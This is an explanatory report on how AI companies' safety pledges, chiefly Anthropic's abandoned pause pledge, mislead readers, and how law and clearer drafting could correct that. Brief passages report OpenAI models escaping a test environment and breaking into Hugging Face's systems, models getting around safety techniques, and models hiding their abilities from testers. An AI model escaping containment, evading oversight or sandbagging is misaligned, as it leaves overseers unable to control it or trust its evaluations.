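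A second experiment, with 444 students, found the same pattern on four of the five measures and added an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. In general, a guilty applicant did better if she had apologized than if she had denied guilt. But when the ruling showed that she had acted deliberately, she did almost as well on most measures after a false denial as after an apology. Kim and colleagues warn that this gives guilty people a reason to lie, and suggest that managers reward honesty more.

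In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested a third response, neither confirming nor denying, and found it a poor choice for both kinds of accusation.

It is less clear that organizations should follow the same advice as individuals. Fuoli et al. note that experiments on individuals have consistently found situations in which apology does worse than denial, whereas crisis communication specialists have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 participants in which apologizing had mixed results for an organization that had acted unethically. Participants found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, and this credibility helped to repair trust, but other judgments about the apology hindered the repair.

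Anthropic's staff and critics disagree about which kind of failure the pause pledge was. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026, which is an admission about competence. Critics who call the change a broken promise question the company's integrity. If Kim and colleagues' results apply here, the same admission could reassure people who accept Bowman's account and confirm the suspicions of people who don't.

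### Reactions to the end of the pause pledge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the new policy in April 2026 with *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rules. But he argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made future coordination harder, with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. In his view, Anthropic's policy now contains only statements of intent, and any company can use the risks its competitors are taking as an excuse to continue.

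Mowshowitz also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important to do so. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November might be too short to count.

For some people, the change was a second disappointment. Ruben Bloom wrote that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier, and gave this as a reason to worry less. When that restraint ended, the scaling policy became the new reason to worry less, and then Anthropic dropped the pause pledge too. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a second violation may hurt trust far more than the first, although they did not test this.

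Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of the criticism. He wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than version 3.0 reflects, that this showed poor judgment, and that he was among those who had acted poorly. Hubinger was less apologetic and maintained that he had only called the policy's conditions clear, not permanent. The sellers in the used-car experiment could likewise have defended themselves by pointing out that their words were true. This similarity doesn't show that Hubinger meant to mislead anyone, but it may explain why the two sides find each other so unreasonable.

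Habryka described a different kind of harm. Anthropic employees had told him they aimed to make their models' weights safe from state-backed hackers and would pause if they couldn't. He thought this kind of security was out of reach and said so repeatedly. When other people told him it was important for the United States to build powerful AI before China did, he answered that China would steal the weights. They replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible.

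If Habryka remembers these conversations correctly, the pledge misled people about what was feasible as well as about what Anthropic intended. Even a sincere company can mislead people about feasibility, because they assume it has checked whether it can do what it promises. Habryka believes some people would have chosen substantially different strategies if they had known how hard the problem was. He does not name anyone who planned around the pledge, and the employees who disagreed with him may have had technical reasons he didn't know about.

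In an essay on GovAI's blog that gives their own views, not the organization's, Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic let people think its pause pledge was binding and failed to correct them. They write that this has lost Anthropic some people's trust, and that it can rebuild that trust only by following through on the new policy. That fits the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, in which good behavior eventually did as much to restore trust as a promise.

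### Measured and predicted costs

| Claimed cost | Evidence | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| People who find out that someone misled them trust that person less | Experiments on paltering and lies | Yes, among strangers in artificial settings |
| People who follow Anthropic closely discount its new commitments | Public statements by critics and readers | No, but several people report it of themselves |
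| People planned around security that Anthropic could not deliver | Habryka's memory of conversations | No |
| AI companies and governments find it harder to cooperate | Mowshowitz's argument | No |
| Rivals weaken their own pledges | Williams and Freund's argument | No, this is a prediction |

The second cost is small but visible. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and proposed "intending" instead. One of Mowshowitz's readers wrote that they no longer took anything Anthropic says at face value. These people pay unusually close attention, so their reactions are weak evidence about recruits or customers in general. The longtime critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had never believed in the policy, so he had no trust to lose. The damage was probably greatest among people who had defended Anthropic.

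Rivals have weakened their pledges, but the dates make it hard to attribute this to version 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added their clauses about competitors in 2025, after Anthropic had added its own but before it dropped its pause pledge in version 3.0. The two companies may have copied Anthropic's clause, or all three may have been responding to the same competition. A better test of Williams and Freund's prediction would be whether a rival weakens its pause conditions after February 2026 and cites Anthropic's reasons.

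Thomas acknowledged that the policy "definitely played some role" in attracting employees who care about safety, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered significantly more. This is evidence that the pledge helped Anthropic recruit, but it doesn't show whether dropping the pledge hurt recruitment. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many candidates turned Anthropic down before and after the change, and why.

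Investors did not obviously mind, since Anthropic raised $65 billion at a record valuation later in 2026 and then sold shares to the public. But investors who want growth may have preferred a company without a pause pledge, so its success with them doesn't show whether safety-minded recruits still trust it.

The effect on regulation is even harder to judge. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to promote voluntary rules when governments had more appetite for strict ones. Thomas replied that the intention was the opposite, since showing that the rules worked at a company should have made it easier to write them into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the commitments may have helped prevent a strict law, but nobody can observe how likely that law was to pass without them.

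General surveys of public trust in AI companies cannot settle these questions. Most respondents have probably never read a safety framework, and their opinions also reflect what they hear about jobs, privacy and the products. Even a poll about Anthropic alone would capture reactions to several events. Mowshowitz, for instance, gives the company credit for standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War, so his overall opinion of it depends on more than its broken pledges. To isolate the effect of an ambiguous pledge, researchers could show a random half of respondents the original wording and the later change, then compare the two halves' trust in the company.

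### Whether to punish a company for revising a pledge

According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely, and that the angry reaction is one more reason to avoid them. The experiments give this argument some support. Kim and colleagues' participants punished an admission of deliberate wrongdoing about as severely as an exposed denial. If people generally react this way, a company that discovers a mistake has a reason to hide it.

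Other companies may also learn not to make promises. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that critics were punishing Anthropic more harshly for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously.

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the pledge and used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and added other safeguards. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

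Mowshowitz agrees that an open retreat is better than a secret one, but he thinks it should still have consequences. Commitments had force because people got angry at companies that broke them, so a company that cites this anger as a reason to stop making commitments is objecting to what made them work. Habryka also thinks people should hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise, even though he considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it.

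The earlier example shows how large a penalty would satisfy both sides. The company could gain 10 by breaking its pledge, but if the pledge was clear, it could expect to lose 16.2 of the 18 that future trust was worth to it.

Everyone notices an announced revision. If people then withdraw all their trust, the company loses 18, so it would do better to break the pledge quietly and hope no one notices. If they don't respond at all, the company will revise the pledge whenever keeping it becomes expensive. A loss between 10 and 16.2 avoids both problems. It is large enough to make the company keep its pledge, but small enough that if the temptation later grows too large, the company still does better to announce the change than to hide it.

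With the vague pledge, the expected loss from a quiet breach was only 7.2, so any response strong enough to discourage an open revision would make a quiet breach more attractive. People can therefore safely be lenient about honest revisions only when pledges are clear enough for them to catch quiet breaches.

A company that is honest about weakening a commitment can still announce the change too late. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 from January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. These discussions were not yet a decision, and the board approved the change only shortly before publication. But versions 2.1 and 2.2, published during that year, still opened by describing a firm commitment. An engineer who joined because of that description would have benefited from a sentence saying that the company was reconsidering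 it.

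## Correcting the record through law and clearer drafting

An engineer might take a job because of a company's safety pledge and learn too late that the company had been reconsidering it. If she sued in the United States, her chances would depend mostly on what else the company had told her, because the law there seldom penalizes silence on its own.

### When silence counts as fraud

A company that keeps quiet about a fact commits fraud only if it had a duty to disclose it, according to *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, a chapter in a legal handbook. Once that duty exists, silence is as serious as a false statement. To decide when it exists, as *Negligent Nondisclosure* explains, courts look to section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Section 551 covers people who are about to do business with each other. One side must take reasonable care to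 tell the other a fact before the deal closes if:

- the two have a relationship of trust, as a lawyer and client do;
- the speaker knows that a partial or ambiguous statement will mislead without it;
- the speaker has learned that an earlier statement is now untrue or misleading;
- the speaker said something false without expecting anyone to act on it, and finds that the other person is about to; or
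- the other person is mistaken about something basic to the deal and would reasonably expect to hear about it.

Alder's executives knew that job candidates misread the word "release", so the rule on ambiguous statements seems to require them to explain it before candidates sign. Under Section 527, a speaker who knows a statement has a true meaning and a false one commits fraud by intending the false one or by not caring which one people take. Alder's original pledge was innocent, but repeating it to candidates after the head of recruitment's report might not be.

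Courts apply fraud law to recruitment. In Lazar v. Superior Court (1996), the California Supreme Court let a man sue an employer that had persuaded him to leave New York for Los Angeles with false assurances about his job security and the company's finances. A candidate at Alder would have a harder case, because she would need to show that the misunderstanding caused her a loss, and a job at a less careful company may pay just as well.

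Her failure to ask what "release" meant might not matter much. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the sellers of a house in Massachusetts advertised it as an apartment building with a good income and did not mention that the apartments violated zoning rules. The court let the buyer undo the purchase, even though he could have found the violations in public records, because half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies". Saying nothing at all would not have been actionable.

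### What investors can complain about

Investors have more legal protection, but most of it also applies only when a company has made a statement. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil. A new international rule was about to limit the fuel's use in shipping. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public filings, and its shares fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Moab, an investor, argued that the company had a legal duty to disclose the threat.

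The justices ruled unanimously that breaking such a duty does not by itself let investors sue under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against securities fraud. Investors must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. It left open how judges should decide whether a statement is a half-truth.

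Azmat (2025), in *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, argues that securities law identifies half-truths too mechanically, ignoring how people use language, and that the older common law is more flexible. Langevoort (2025) says the requirement of a prior duty to speak came from an insider trading case in which the traders were anonymous and truly silent. He regrets that the Supreme Court extended it to companies. His complaint is reasonable, since a company that talks to investors every quarter is rarely silent in the way those traders were.

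Two other duties roughly correspond to early misunderstanding and drift. A company has a duty to correct a statement if it discovers the statement was false when made. A duty to update would apply to a statement that was true when made but that later events have made misleading. Rosenblum, in *An Issuer's Duty Under Rule 10b-5 to Correct and Update*, called this area murky, and courts still disagree about it. The federal appeals court in Chicago accepts the duty to correct but rejects the duty to update. Time Warner had told investors it was looking for partners to help pay its debts, and in 1993 the federal appeals court in New York held that the company might have to disclose another plan once it was seriously considering one.

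Under the New York court's reasoning, a company that advertises a pause pledge to investors might have to warn them once it seriously considers dropping the pledge. The investors would still have to show that the pledge was important to a reasonable investor. The ruling would not help the engineer unless she had bought shares.

### Puffery and consumer protection

Companies can also defend a vague statement as puffery, meaning talk so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard won on similar grounds in 2017 after its chief executive violated the code of ethics it promoted. The appeals court called such codes "inherently aspirational". More definite statements are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the coal company Massey Energy, a federal judge in 2012 let investors sue the company over its repeated claims about safety.

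The puffery defense gives companies a reason to be vague. "We will launch responsibly" is probably puffery, but a company that wants its admirers to keep mistaking it for a promise is still deceiving them in the moral sense, even if a judge might find their trust unreasonable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses a consumer-protection test that depends less on the company's intent. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. When an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

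| Rule | When does silence count? | State of mind | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 551 | Before a deal, in the situations listed above | The speaker knows the fact | The other party to the deal |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | When it makes a statement misleading | Intent or recklessness | Investors and the securities regulator |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Also when the law requires the fact in a filing to sell shares | None, for the company | Buyers of those shares |
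| FTC deception test | When it leaves consumers with a misleading impression | None | The FTC |

Birch did not know that candidates were misreading its pledge, so morally it was negligent rather than deceptive. If it had made the same pledge to customers, the pledge could still have been deceptive under the FTC's test. The law is stricter than moral judgment here because a regulator wants the misleading claim gone whether or not anyone is to blame for it. But the law does little for people who never buy, sell or sign anything, such as someone who stopped pressing for regulation because of a pledge and who has no deal to undo.

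States have their own consumer protection laws. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings. The allegations concern a consumer product more than a safety framework.

### What the AI statutes add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

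SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, about how the company manages that risk, and about whether it is following its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The statute settles two disputes over wording that companies had left vague. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, so Google could no longer publish a safety report three weeks after launch. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. Under that definition, Alder would be deploying a model if it gave business partners access, but not if it gave access to outside testers.

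California's SB 53 gives a company thirty days after changing its framework to explain the change, so the company can still weaken the framework and release a model before giving its reasons. It can also keep its firmer pledges in a document other than the framework. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy would not necessarily violate SB 53, although a misleading statement about that policy might.

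New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's text more closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding and which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks, with a record of how and why each version changed. They have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office may therefore know exactly what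 a company's pledge means when the company's recruits do not.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was about ambiguous wording. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such models. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

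OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it said that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think the model had that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and was relying on substitutes.

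Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This second criticism is stronger. If the text was ambiguous, the Midas Project's reading was a reasonable one, and OpenAI published its own reading in the document accompanying the launch, when the rule would already have applied. In OpenAI's favor, it stated its interpretation openly.

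SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework but does not settle whose reading of an unclear sentence prevails. In contract cases, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. Courts are also reluctant to impose penalties under unclear rules, and a judge could apply either principle here. The exemption for good-faith statements would not resolve the question, because it applies to the ban on misleading statements, not the duty to comply. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

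Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little, since a company may adopt any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The law also has gaps outside its rules on frameworks. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

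### Founding promises and share sales

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in 2026, shows how hard it is to enforce a founding promise. A plaintiff can lose such a case because nobody made a binding promise, because he sued too late, or because he cannot prove that he was harmed. A loss therefore does not by itself show that people were wrong about what the founders had said.

Public officials achieved more by negotiating. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained twenty concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, in decisions about safety and security. The mission is still vague, but officials can now ask whether directors are following it.

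Selling shares to the public made Anthropic more careful about its wording. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic linked its legal structure to its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, then defined what that structure requires. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public benefit, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Investors can't tell from this duty which interest will prevail.

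The risk factors are blunter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. But these warnings are part of about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry, but a month later it postponed a training run on its own.

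Anthropic also updated the filing faster than it had ever updated readers of its scaling policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the 2 November amendment added a statement that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven research. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Section 11 gave it a strong reason to keep investors informed before the sale, and the legal protection that public companies get for many forecasts does not cover a first sale of shares.

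### Rewriting a vague pledge

Most people will never sue a company over its pledges, so they depend on how well the company writes them. Suppose Alder has published this pledge: "Outside experts will thoroughly test our most advanced models before release." The table gives a replacement for it, one part at a time.

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Strength | "This is a policy that we may change, not a permanent promise. We will follow it until a change takes effect." |
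| Trigger | "It applies before we give anyone outside the company, except testers, a model that beats all our earlier models on any test in List A." |
| Measurement | "Two outside organizations must each have the version we plan to release for at least thirty days, and must complete the tests in List B." |
| Decision-maker | "The board's safety committee decides whether we have met these conditions. If the full board overrules it, we will say so publicly within seven days." |
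| Escape clause | "To repair a dangerous flaw in a model that people are already using, we may release a new version after three days of testing if it scores no higher on List A. We will report each repair within seven days." |
| Notice of change | "We will announce any change to this policy or its lists ninety days before it takes effect. It will not apply to models already in training when we announce it." |

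If Alder announces on 1 March that it is cutting the thirty days to ten, the change takes effect on 30 May, and the model it is training in March still gets thirty days. A candidate with a job offer in April can learn both facts before she resigns. The words "the version we plan to release" stop Alder from giving testers a weaker copy. Because the notice rule also covers the lists, Alder can't quietly remove a hard test.

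The new text still has a serious gap because it omits what happens if a model does badly on the tests. Many readers will assume that Alder would hold the model back, although it has promised only to complete the tests. If Alder doesn't intend to commit to holding it back, it should add, "We may release a model despite a bad result, but we will publish the result first." That sentence is unattractive, and a company that refuses to include it probably knows that readers will otherwise expect a model that does badly to be held back.

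Hardly anyone will read all this, so the one-line summary must not sound firmer than the policy. Alder could use "Outsiders test our most capable new models for thirty days before customers get them, with an exception for urgent repairs, under a policy we can change with ninety days' notice." It should also list its hopes for the industry separately, as Anthropic did in version 3 of its policy, and label the lists carefully. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected to a scheme in which "public goals" are not commitments and the commitments are not really commitments either.

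### Finding and correcting misreadings

Alder could test the wording before publishing it by asking people about a specific case: "A business partner gets the model while outside experts are still testing it. Has the company broken its pledge?" Asking them whether the pledge is clear is not much use, because someone who has misread it will often say yes.

Even a small test helps. If one reader in ten misunderstands a sentence, interviewing five readers gives a 41% chance of finding at least one who misunderstands it (1 − 0.9⁵), and interviewing twenty gives an 88% chance. Alder should test recruits, customers and investors separately, since a misreading may be common in one group and absent in the others. After publication, recruiters can record candidates' questions, and someone with the authority to change the text should read them every month.

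When Alder finds a common mistake, it can put a dated note beside the pledge: "Some readers think that a failed test stops a release. It does not." The note should state both the mistake and the correct answer, because people who are sure they understand a policy have little reason to reread it. Alder should also send the note directly to candidates with open offers. Anthropic already posts old versions of its policy with the edits marked, which helps readers see what changed but doesn't help those who misread a sentence that stayed the same.

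A company shouldn't be the only judge of whether readers understand its commitments, because it may profit from their mistakes. An outside reviewer could choose the questions, interview the readers and publish the error rates. The reviewer wouldn't need access to secret models, so the review would cost much less than a safety audit. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project can do a rougher version for free by asking a company about a specific case and publishing its answer, or noting that it didn't reply.

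### What precision costs

Exact rules go out of date. Alder's lists of tests might be useless in a year, and its thirty days might be too short for a model that can hide its abilities. A company can limit this by setting a date to review each number, much as SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks, and the state to revisit the law, every year. But reviews also give a company regular chances to weaken its pledge, which is one reason to require notice.

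Legal liability may discourage companies from making pledges at all. Under SB 53, a company that promises thirty days of testing risks a penalty if it stops after twenty-nine, but it would risk much less by promising "appropriate" testing. *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* offers some reassurance, using a mathematical model of how managers decide what to tell investors. When the law bans half-truths, managers in the model disclose more kinds of information because investors become more suspicious of silence. Adding a duty to update does not change what managers disclose at first.

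That result applies only partly to pledges, because it concerns information that managers already have, while a pledge concerns what a company will do later. Investors also probably punish silence more reliably than recruits or the public do.

Strict rules can also favor rich companies. When OpenAI proposed tougher security requirements for California in August 2026, the head of a company that sells AI control systems told Fortune (2026) that competitors might have to spend significantly more to meet them. A small company can publish a clearly worded commitment for little money, but meeting a demanding one may be expensive.

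Antitrust law creates a different problem for pledges that depend on what competitors do. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported that month. Supporting the same policy in public is not in itself an agreement, and the lawsuit does not prove that one existed. But a lawyer who has read the complaint may well advise against a sentence like "We will pause for six months if our three main rivals do the same", because it resembles an offer to make such an agreement.

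A company can reduce that risk by tying its pledge to, for example, its own test results, a law that applies to everyone, or published evidence about other companies' safeguards, rather than to its rivals' consent. If its lawyers still want the condition left open, it can say so publicly, so that recruits know not to count on a pause. It could write, "We have not decided whether we would pause if others did, partly for legal reasons."
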